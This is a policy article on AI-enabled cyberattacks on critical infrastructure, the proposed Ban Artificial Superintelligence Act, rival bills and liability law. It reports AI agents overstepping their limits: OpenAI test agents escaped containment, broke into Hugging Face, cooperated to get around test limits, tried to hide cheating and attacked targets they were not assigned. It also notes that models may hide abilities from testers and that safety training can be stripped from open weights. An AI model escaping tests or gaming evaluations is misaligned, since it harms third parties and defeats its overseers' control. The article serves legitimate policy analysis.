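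Attackers can also do more harm to a hospital by hacking it directly than by hacking the grid, because backup generators can restore power but not locked patient records. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared American hospitals during ransomware attacks with similar hospitals that had not been attacked, and estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. It is difficult to prove that an attack caused any one death. When a woman died in 2020 after an attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to another city, prosecutors could not establish that the delay had killed her. In London, King's College Hospital found that a long wait for a blood test, caused by a 2024 attack on a laboratory company, had contributed to a patient's death.

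Healthcare and energy companies are among ARTEX's targets, but the FBI's advisory named no hospital that attackers had breached with it, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. In another ARTEX attack, the attackers broke into the backup company ConnectWise and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' environments. Contrary to a common exaggeration, the article says, this does not mean they got into all of them.

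The NCSC forecasts that AI-powered malware will probably be used in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says that the danger comes from old flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long, and that AI has not created new kinds of attack, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

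Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* reports that Horne's agency handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and traced three-quarters of them to hostile states or linked groups. Some of these attackers had gained access that they could use in a war. Russia's hackers could cause blackouts without AI a decade ago, so political restraint probably protects many grids as much as technology does. AI matters more if it gives the same ability to criminals or small groups that have less to fear from retaliation. Open weights would help those groups most, since governments can usually find skilled people or train their own models.

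Sanders's second disaster, a blackout that shuts down hospitals, is plausible. Hackers have caused blackouts, and both blackouts and cyberattacks on hospitals have killed people. In tests, AI models can carry out many of the steps in such attacks. Nobody appears to have publicly tied a blackout or a patient's death to an AI model. A direct attack on several hospitals would be more likely than a blackout that shuts them down.

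### Nuclear plants

Hackers have reached nuclear sites before. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and disabled a safety display for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and operators had an older display that the worm could not affect. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian site that enriches uranium and has no power reactor. Stuxnet is still relevant because it reached controls that were not connected to the internet, probably on a USB stick.

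To cause a serious accident, an attacker would first have to break into the plant's business network, which AI makes easier. But many plants connect their control systems to that network through a data diode, a device that sends information out and physically can't carry anything back. Hacking can't change that, so the attacker would need an employee, an infected laptop or a supplier's software update to get past it. AI could help most with breaking into the supplier, whose computers are usually on the internet.

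The attacker would then face the reactor's protection system, which is separate from the controls that operators use every day. Several independent sets of sensors measure conditions such as temperature and pressure. If enough of them detect a problem, the system drops or drives control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction. Operators can do the same by hand, and in many designs the rods fall by gravity when the power fails. Some plants use older, hard-wired protection systems with no software to hack.

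Hackers can reach safety systems, however. In 2017 they got into the computers that protected a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia from explosions. They apparently made a mistake, and the system shut the plant down, as it was designed to do when something went wrong. An AI model might make fewer mistakes or more, and no public test comes close to showing which is true for an attack on a nuclear plant.

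A reactor can still overheat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the core continues to give off heat. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces about 180 megawatts (6%) just after shutdown and about 15 megawatts (0.5%) a day later. Most existing plants need powered pumps to remove this heat, so a plant that loses its connection to the grid relies on diesel generators and batteries. The 2003 blackout shut down nine American reactors, and their emergency systems kept the cores cool. To overheat the core, an attacker would have to cut the plant off from the grid, disable the generators and stop staff from connecting the portable pumps that many plants bought after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

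Fukushima is the better comparison for a modern plant. A tsunami flooded its generators, three cores melted and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, although many more people died from the strain of the evacuation.

Chernobyl's reactor design made a much more violent accident possible. In most power reactors, the chain reaction weakens if the cooling water boils away, but at Chernobyl it grew stronger. On 26 April 1986, operators ran a test at low power with important safety systems switched off. When they tried to shut the reactor down, the graphite tips of its control rods briefly increased the power, and the reactor exploded. It lacked the strong containment building that surrounds most Western reactors, and a fire spread radioactive material across Europe for days. Two workers died that night, and 28 other people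 died of acute radiation sickness within months. A United Nations-backed group later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation.

The claim that an AI cyberattack could cause "another Chernobyl" is unsupported. That accident depended on the reactor's physics, which a hacker cannot reproduce in a different type of reactor. A few reactors of the same type still operate in Russia, but engineers changed their fuel and control rods after the accident. A hack could plausibly force a nuclear plant to shut down or steal its designs. A meltdown like Fukushima's is physically possible, but nobody has demonstrated that an attacker could disable the separate cooling and backup systems for long enough to cause one. AI also does not remove the need to get past equipment that is not on any network.

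## What the proposed pause and ban would do

Sanders's remedy for these dangers, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would regulate how companies build AI models and would address cyberattacks only indirectly. The list of provisions that Sanders and Casar published mentions "unauthorized cyberattacks" once, as an example of an ability that a new federal department would make developers remove.

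Bernie Sanders's Senate office presented the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own promises. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their technology safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Under those promises, each company decides when it has to stop, but the bill would take that decision away.

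### How the bill defines superintelligence

Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would ban building artificial superintelligence as well as deploying it. A company could therefore break the law without releasing anything.

The definition of superintelligence became narrower during September. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, and did not mention modification. That omission matters for open-weight models, which users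 can retrain. Under the earlier wording, a developer might have broken the ban by publishing a model that was not superintelligent but that others could easily make so.

Casar also pointed to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include systems' ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify their own functions. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban systems that display them. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which is much less strict than a ban. If the bill bans every model that can deceive people, it bans some that already exist. Walker reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is more consistent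 with Stan's description.

### Advanced AI and the length of the pause

The pause would cover systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Engineers often estimate the total by multiplying three numbers: 6, the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and trains on 17 trillion tokens would just reach the threshold:

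6 × 10¹¹ × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵

DeepSeek's V3, one of the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters to process each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. An efficient developer could legally keep building capable models during the pause. The small, cheap models that hackers favour are the most likely to stay below the threshold.

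The European Union's AI Act uses the same number, but exceeding it triggers extra safety duties and doesn't stop development. S. 2938, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, set the threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It also allowed the energy secretary to propose a different definition for Congress to approve, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills. A way to change the number is useful because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

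Stan reports that the pause would begin immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The company would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call.

Because the pause would end when these conditions are met, not on a set date, the president would have a lot of influence over its length. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules. Even a president who wanted the new department to succeed would need time to staff it. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed most of its agencies within four months of the law that created it in November 2002, but those agencies already had staff. A Department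 of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay far more than the government does, so the pause would probably last more than a year.

The official summaries describe a pause on development but no order to withdraw models already in service, so people could presumably keep using today's chatbots in the meantime.

### The department, foreign agreements and penalties

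The department would have a Cabinet seat and a board of scientists to advise it. It would monitor the most capable systems from development through use, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

Removing an ability is harder when the developer plans to publish the weights. Training a closed model to refuse hacking requests gives some protection, but Anthropic's experiment with GLM-5.3 showed that someone with the weights can easily undo such training. The department would have to require a more durable method, such as leaving data about hacking out of the training. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it made only a modest difference to the model's hacking score.

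The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The department would work with the State Department on the agreements. Congress can tell a president to seek a treaty, but other countries, including China, would still have to agree to it.

People who violated or tried to evade the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Because this penalty applies to the pause as well as the ban, an engineer who secretly trained an ordinary chatbot above the threshold could in principle go to prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), this means forcing a company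 to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

### Four cases

How well the bill fits the harm Altman described depends on which model an attacker uses.

The bill would not stop attacks that use model weights already downloaded, because a pause on development does not remove copies people already have. American cloud companies might need a charter to keep selling access to the larger models, which would inconvenience some attackers, but others would use a foreign host or their own machines. These attacks could get worse during the pause, because programs like ARTEX make existing models more useful to hackers and can be improved without any training.

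The bill would delay attacks that use a new open-weight model from an American company, and might prevent them. A company that wanted to train a successor to Amazon's Ergo above the threshold would have to wait until the pause ended, obtain a charter and then persuade the department to approve the release. The department could refuse if the model was too good at hacking. This is the strongest protection the bill offers against the incidents Altman was talking about, because the government would act before publication, after which no one can stop an open model from spreading.

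Stopping an American release protects a hospital only if the attacker has no good substitute. The leading open-weight models come from China, and the attackers that CrowdStrike and other researchers identified mostly used them. Stopping the release would matter more if American companies led in open weights, or if the new model were much better at hacking than anything Chinese developers had published. The pause would not apply to a model below the threshold.

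The bill would not affect attacks made with **a new open-weight model from China**, at least at first. An American court can't easily punish engineers in Beijing for training a model there, and a ban on using it in the United States would mainly affect people who obey the law. Export controls could delay the model by making advanced chips scarcer, but some chips still get through. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

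An American pause might also slow Chinese developers who train on the outputs of American models, as Amodei complains they do, because they would gain somewhat less from this if those models stopped improving. Only an agreement with China could prevent the release, and it would have to cover dangerous open models as well as superintelligence, which the bill's sponsors emphasise.

The bill best fits the case of a closed model that breaks out during testing. The models that attacked Hugging Face were among the most capable in the world and almost certainly above the threshold. If the pause had been in force before OpenAI trained them, they would not have existed and the attack would not have happened. A pause that began after training would do less, because it is unclear whether testing a finished model counts as developing it.

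After the pause ended, the bill would make such attacks less likely but wouldn't rule them out. Requiring approval before public release would come too late to prevent an escape like that of OpenAI's agents, which happened before the models were released. The requirement to submit a plan before development is more useful, because an official could ask how the company had sealed its test environment and who would respond to an alarm. Those questions might also have helped prevent one of Meta's models from breaking into another company. MeriTalk reports that the model had internet access because someone had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI's staff received an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue, and an outside inspector with the power to stop it might have decided differently. But government testers also make mistakes, as when AISI lost control of agents in its own evaluation.

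So the bill would do most to reduce attacks by closed models during testing, while Altman was talking about attacks with open models. It is better suited to the worst disasters in Sanders's range. In the invented example in which open models cause $10 billion of severe incidents a year and a 1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the bill would prevent little of the $10 billion in damage. But lowering the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $10 billion a year, as much as preventing all the smaller incidents. Whether an American pause would lower that chance depends heavily on China.

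### Would China overtake the United States?

Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill during the week of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The day before, Trump had told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead. Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so he was probably describing a race to build better AI of every kind. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

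The strongest case for the objection comes from comparing the length of the pause with the size of the American lead. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models in hacking. If Chinese developers kept their pace, they would reach the American level within months of the pause starting and then pass it, before the new department had finished hiring. They might slow down once they had no American models to learn from, and they have fewer advanced chips. But a pause of a year or more would put most of the lead at risk.

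Sanders replied that the two countries could make a deal. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that "Ronald Reagan, arch-conservative, was smart enough" to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Casar made the same Cold War comparison in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

The example of Reagan and Gorbachev supports a treaty better than it supports stopping first. Under their 1987 agreement, both countries destroyed their medium-range missiles and let inspectors verify it. The United States had kept its missiles until then and had begun deploying new ones in Europe in 1983, partly to get the Soviet Union to negotiate. Sanders's bill would start the American pause at once and ask China to follow. A law that started the pause only when China accepted the same limits would be closer to what Reagan did, but it would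 have no effect until then.

Inspectors would also find training harder to check than missiles. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, from 2022, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 290,000 chip-days, so 3,000 chips could do it in a little over three months. A building with 3,000 chips is small by the industry's standards and easy to hide among ordinary data centres. An agreement that covered only the very largest training runs would be easier to verify. It could still be worth having if superintelligence needs that much computing, though nobody knows whether it does.

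Sanders's argument is stronger if loss of control is the main danger. A country gains nothing by being the first to build a system it can't control, and a system that escaped in California would threaten Americans regardless of how advanced China's AI was. This answers the objection about falling behind China in superintelligence, but falling behind in ordinary advanced models, which also help with defence and cybersecurity, would put the United States at a real disadvantage.

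Some people who share Sanders's worry would begin with diplomacy. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, called for an urgent agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had argued for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, Roll Call reported.

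### What would the country give up?

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours faster innovation, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". He said in a statement that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). He was responding to the announcement of 3 September, before the sponsors had published the bill's text.

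Castro's objection applies more to the pause than to the ban. Medical researchers could keep using today's models, and some specialised tools fall far below the threshold. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a thousandth of 10²⁵ operations to train. But the threshold would cover the large general models that people increasingly use for research. If the next generation of these models would have led to a new treatment a year sooner, a one-year pause would make patients wait that extra year. Castro, Sanders and Casar have not estimated how much such delays would harm patients.

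The ban could forgo much greater benefits than the pause, because superintelligence might do far more good than today's AI if people could control it. The ban would also be permanent unless a later Congress repealed it. Sanders could reply that the public can't count on benefits from a machine nobody can control. That is a reasonable argument for a ban that lasts until someone solves the problem of control, but a weaker one for a ban that, unlike the pause, has no condition for lifting it.

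### Can anyone recognise superintelligence in advance?

The definition does not say whether to compare a model with the average person or the best expert. A model may outperform the first but not the second, so the choice could decide whether it is legal. AI systems also have very uneven abilities, so two reasonable officials could count the domains differently and disagree about whether a model exceeds people in most of them. Defendants facing a possible 20-year sentence would have a strong reason to challenge the law as too vague, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not make clear what it forbids.

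S. 2938 took a similar approach. Its definition of superintelligence combined superhuman performance with the ability to operate autonomously for a long time. That narrows the category, but officials would still have to decide how much of each a system needs to qualify.

Timing is a harder problem, because the ban forbids building superintelligence, but developers usually learn what a model can do by testing it after training. A company could therefore break the law before it had any evidence that it was doing so. The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, since inspectors can measure enriched uranium before anyone makes a bomb from it.

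The bill partly solves this with the precursor characteristics and the plans that companies must submit. Officials could look for self-modification or deception in early versions of a model and stop the work before it became superintelligent. But a model might hide an ability during a test, and testers can miss one by asking the wrong questions. By contrast, a company can work out before training begins whether a model will cross the computing threshold, but the amount of computing only roughly predicts danger.

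Together these tests could support a cautious licensing system, in which officials stop a project whenever they see warning signs, but the tests are a weak basis for sending someone to prison. Congress could improve the bill by punishing acts that people can know in advance are illegal, such as training without a charter or hiding test results, and letting the department decide which models are too close to superintelligence.

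### Existing models can already do serious damage

The most direct objection to the pause in the argument with Altman is that it would come too late. Attackers are already stealing data from banks and ministries with models that anyone can download. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which can take over a well-protected simulated network, would presumably stay in service.

Sanders's supporters can still argue that a pause would give defenders time to repair software. Thousands of known flaws are probably still unfixed, so defenders need people to write and install fixes more than they need a model that finds flaws better. If models stopped improving for a year, maintainers could work through the flaws that current models can find, without a stronger model finding thousands more every few months.

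The benefit would be smaller if only American companies stopped. Chinese open-weight models would keep improving and find new flaws, while American defenders would be limited to the closed models they had when the pause began. A pause would therefore help most against attackers who depend on American models, such as those who trick Claude or ChatGPT into helping them.

### Regulation without a ban

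Congress also has bills that would regulate the most capable models without stopping their development. In early December, Hashim and colleagues identified three serious ones: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, a draft, would also make developers liable for some of what their models do.

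The FRONTIER Act came out of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft applied its main duties to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue that had trained a frontier model. A revenue test spares small companies, but it is a poor guide to the danger from open-weight models, because a start-up with little revenue can publish a model that hacks as well as one from OpenAI.

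Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), companies would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would pause one company for a specific reason instead of pausing all of them. But an official would have to recognise the risk in time, and OpenAI itself did not connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July.

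The original plan would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan has since revised the bill, and her version leaves stronger state laws in place. It sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by 4 December.

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Schiff explained in October that he did not trust voluntary promises because there is "too much profit motive" and a company that takes more care than its competitors risks falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A law would remove that disadvantage among American companies,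 but they could still fall behind Chinese ones.

Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a voluntary process, created by Trump in June, through which developers share models with the government before release. By December the White House had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. A president can drop these arrangements, whereas a law would stay in force until Congress changed it.

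For the harm Altman described, the MONITOR Act would do nearly as much as Sanders's bill, with much smaller drawbacks. Both would let the government stop an American company from publishing a dangerous open-weight model, but neither could recall weights already in circulation or prevent a release in Beijing. Sanders's bill goes further mainly by covering models before release, while a company is training or testing them. People who fear break-outs and loss of control therefore have a reason to prefer it, or to want Schiff's bill to cover testing as well, but those who mostly fear criminals with downloaded models have little reason to prefer a pause.

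The two dangers need different treatment. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down. Such a shutdown could have shortened the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI had noticed it sooner. The requirement would be nearly useless for an open-weight model, because the developer can't shut down copies running on other people's computers.

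### The bill's prospects

Sanders sponsored the bill in the Senate and Casar in the House, and their announcements name no other sponsors. The bill did not have a number when they unveiled it. Some of its supporters work for the companies it would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, expected the current path to end in an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times.

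The newspaper described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and by mid-September the full House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills that a House committee had approved over the summer. In December Sanders was still asking the Senate to act. Hashim and colleagues left his bill out of their list of serious proposals and called the SAFE AI Act the first to address the pace of development directly. Sanders's pause had already addressed it in September, much more bluntly, so they apparently did not think his bill had a realistic chance.

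The Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which should make hearings on AI easier to arrange but will not make Sanders's bill law. Trump opposes even much lighter regulation and could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Many Democrats would also have to choose it over the bills from Schiff and Trahan. Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it, because unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January.

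## Who is liable when an AI model is used in an attack

Until Congress passes one of these bills, Sanders's warning that the law applies to everyone who makes a model, "open-source or not", depends on laws that mostly predate AI agents. Under criminal law, prosecutors can seek prison or a fine for a developer, and under civil law, victims can sue for money. American law usually holds people responsible for what they do or carelessly allow, and much less often for what a stranger does with something they published, so Sanders's warning is more accurate for closed models than for open ones.

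### Hacking law and intent

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It forbids intentionally accessing a computer without permission and taking information, and knowingly sending code to cause damage. It also forbids intentionally accessing a computer without permission and recklessly causing damage. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway.

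A criminal who uses AI to break into a bank clearly has the required intent, but the law is much less clear when AI agents break in and nobody wanted them to. No court has decided how to measure intent in that situation, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, by three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). They think prosecutors could use the recklessness offence against a company that switched off a model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it a route to the internet.

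Recklessness applies only to the damage, however, so prosecutors would still have to prove that someone intentionally accessed the victim's computer. That would be difficult because OpenAI's staff meant their agents to stay inside the test. A legal commentary published by Mondaq makes the same point about the Hugging Face breach and suggests that negligence may fit better.

The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) compared the breach to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction. He had not meant to do any damage, but he had meant his program to enter other people's computers, and that was the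 intent the court required. It would be hard to prove that OpenAI had the same intent.

Ted Lieu, the congressman behind the AI Kill Switch Act, argued in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that a human who had done what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony. He is probably right, but prosecutors can't charge a model, and the people who ran the models lacked a human hacker's intent. Trump's June order made AI cases a priority under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act but didn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

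Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only if someone has violated it, so they face the same problem with intent. The act doesn't allow suits over negligent software design, so a hospital couldn't use it to sue a developer for designing a model carelessly. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asked whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm should be an offence. No federal law clearly makes this an offence now.

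### Negligence, defective products and modified models

To win a negligence suit, the victim does not have to prove intent, but must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected most suits over runaway agents to be negligence suits. They noted that if break-ins became more frequent, it would be easier to argue that they were foreseeable.

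In many states, victims generally can't recover financial losses through a negligence suit unless they also suffered an injury or property damage. An injured patient would not have this problem, but a company that paid experts to clean up its servers might.

Under product liability, the maker of a defective product is sometimes liable even if it was careful. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have applied them unevenly to software. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead without deciding whether the chatbot was defective. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would settle whether product liability covers AI systems by treating them as products. For most claims of defective design, the bill, as published on congress.wiki,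 would require the victim to show that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design.

Open-weight models also raise the question of who is responsible after someone else has changed the product. New York's highest court considered a similar case in 1980, after a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine and a young worker's hand was crushed. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a defective design, even if it could have foreseen the change. Other states give more weight to whether the manufacturer should have expected the change.

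Recent proposals differ on who is responsible after someone modifies an AI model. The AI LEAD Act counts anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A draft bill by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn does the same if that person also uses the system, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, keeps the original developer responsible unless someone alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably".

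Whether a change was foreseeable could decide a case about an open-weight model. Removing a model's safeguards is a substantial change, but developers can easily foresee it, since people published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. The developer would probably remain liable under the institute's bill, but New York's 1980 rule would probably protect it.

### A criminal group shuts down a hospital

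Suppose a criminal group downloads an American company's open-weight model, trains it to stop refusing hacking requests and uses it to lock a hospital's records. The hospital turns ambulances away and a patient dies.

Prosecutors could charge the members of the group under the CFAA, which allows a life sentence for people who damage computers on purpose and knowingly or recklessly cause a death. Anyone who supplied the altered model to help with the attack could be charged as an accomplice. The original developer almost certainly committed no crime, because knowing that some strangers will misuse a product does not usually make its maker an accomplice. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2025, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's suit accusing American gunmakers of helping dealers supply drug cartels.

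The patient's family could sue the group but would probably never collect, especially if its members lived abroad. The hospital would be a more practical defendant, because it owed the patient care and may have neglected its security. Teiranni Kidd sued the Alabama hospital where she gave birth during a 2019 ransomware attack. Her daughter was born with severe brain damage and later died.

To win a case against the model's developer, the family would first have to show which model the group used. The developer would have no records of the attack.

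The family would then have to show that the attack probably would not have succeeded without that model. Suppose the group would have had a 70% chance of succeeding with another model. There is then only a 30% chance that the attack would have failed without this developer's model, and civil courts normally require more than 50%. As developers publish more capable models, attackers have more substitutes, so it becomes harder to blame an attack on any one release, even if attacks become more common.

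It would be easier to show that the attack was foreseeable, since AI companies and governments have warned about such attacks for years. Courts sometimes decide that a stranger's crime breaks the link between a careless act and the harm, but they are less likely to do so when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless.

Finally, the family would need to identify what a careful developer would have done differently. Leaving hacking data out of training made only a modest difference to Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a lawyer would struggle to prove the same precaution would have saved the patient. The family would have a better case against a developer that had found its model could attack hospitals and published it anyway. The licence might say the developer accepts no liability, but the patient never agreed to it.

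Under current law, Sanders's promise to hold the creators of open models accountable would probably fail in most cases like this one. If the developer were in Beijing, the family would also have to persuade an American court that it had jurisdiction over the company, and then find assets in a country where the family could collect.

### A company's agent escapes from a test

A developer whose own agent breaks into another company during a test is much more exposed to liability, because no outside criminal comes between its decisions and the harm. Its staff chose the task, decided which safeguards to switch off and built the test environment. A court can order the developer to hand over its records of all this, so the victim wouldn't have to guess which model broke in.

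In OpenAI's case, there is also good evidence that staff could have foreseen trouble. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were already working together in May to get around the limits of their test environment. That month, researchers from several universities and AI companies, including OpenAI, also published a paper on ExploitGym, the test the agents later tried to cheat on. The blogger seldo pointed out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 successes in that paper did not count because the model had exploited a different flaw from the one it was assigned. That is much less serious than escaping from the test, but it showed that the models did not always stick to their assigned targets.

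OpenAI could answer that it had isolated the test and that the agents escaped through an unknown flaw. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka stresses that breaking into a real company was never the assigned task. This is a good defence against a charge of intentional hacking but a weaker one against negligence, since OpenAI let the test continue after the alarm on 27 June. Anthropic might try to share the blame for its own incidents with an outside supplier, which, Lieu writes, had given Anthropic's models internet access by mistake.

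Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they weakened a safeguard, how they planned to contain the model and who approved the decision. A documented risk analysis can help a company defend itself against a claim of recklessness, but it could also help the victim if it shows that staff understood the danger and did little about it.

In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes making these suits easier by letting a jury hear the case, without further evidence that the developer was careless, if a model's behavior closely resembles a crime. This would help Hugging Face, because a break-in with stolen passwords looks like a crime even when a model carries it out. But the company's known losses were limited, so it might recover little even if it won. By early December, neither prosecutors nor the companies whose systems the agents entered appear to have taken OpenAI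 or Anthropic to court over these break-ins.

### Florida's request to halt new models

Florida has used the Hugging Face breach in a wider case against OpenAI and Altman. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, sued them in June, alleging that they hid ChatGPT's dangers from the public. Prosecutors had earlier reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025.

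On 28 September Uthmeier asked a state court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), his 39-page motion cites the breach and the executives' own words. Uthmeier argued that they had asked the government to "tie them to the mast" and that he was answering their cry for help. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only with more safeguards in place. The pause ended on 1 October, so an order would restrict the company more now than when Uthmeier asked for it.

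The request is close to Sanders's pause, but it would apply to only one company. It is also an odd fit for a lawsuit that is mostly about protecting consumers and children. Other orders Uthmeier wants, such as keeping minors in Florida off ChatGPT, follow more naturally from his complaint. Calling ChatGPT safe may have misled Floridians, but that alone is a weak reason for a state judge to control how OpenAI trains future models.

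Uthmeier also called in September for a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crime, which suggests that existing law does not clearly make those companies criminally liable.

### New rules on reporting and liability

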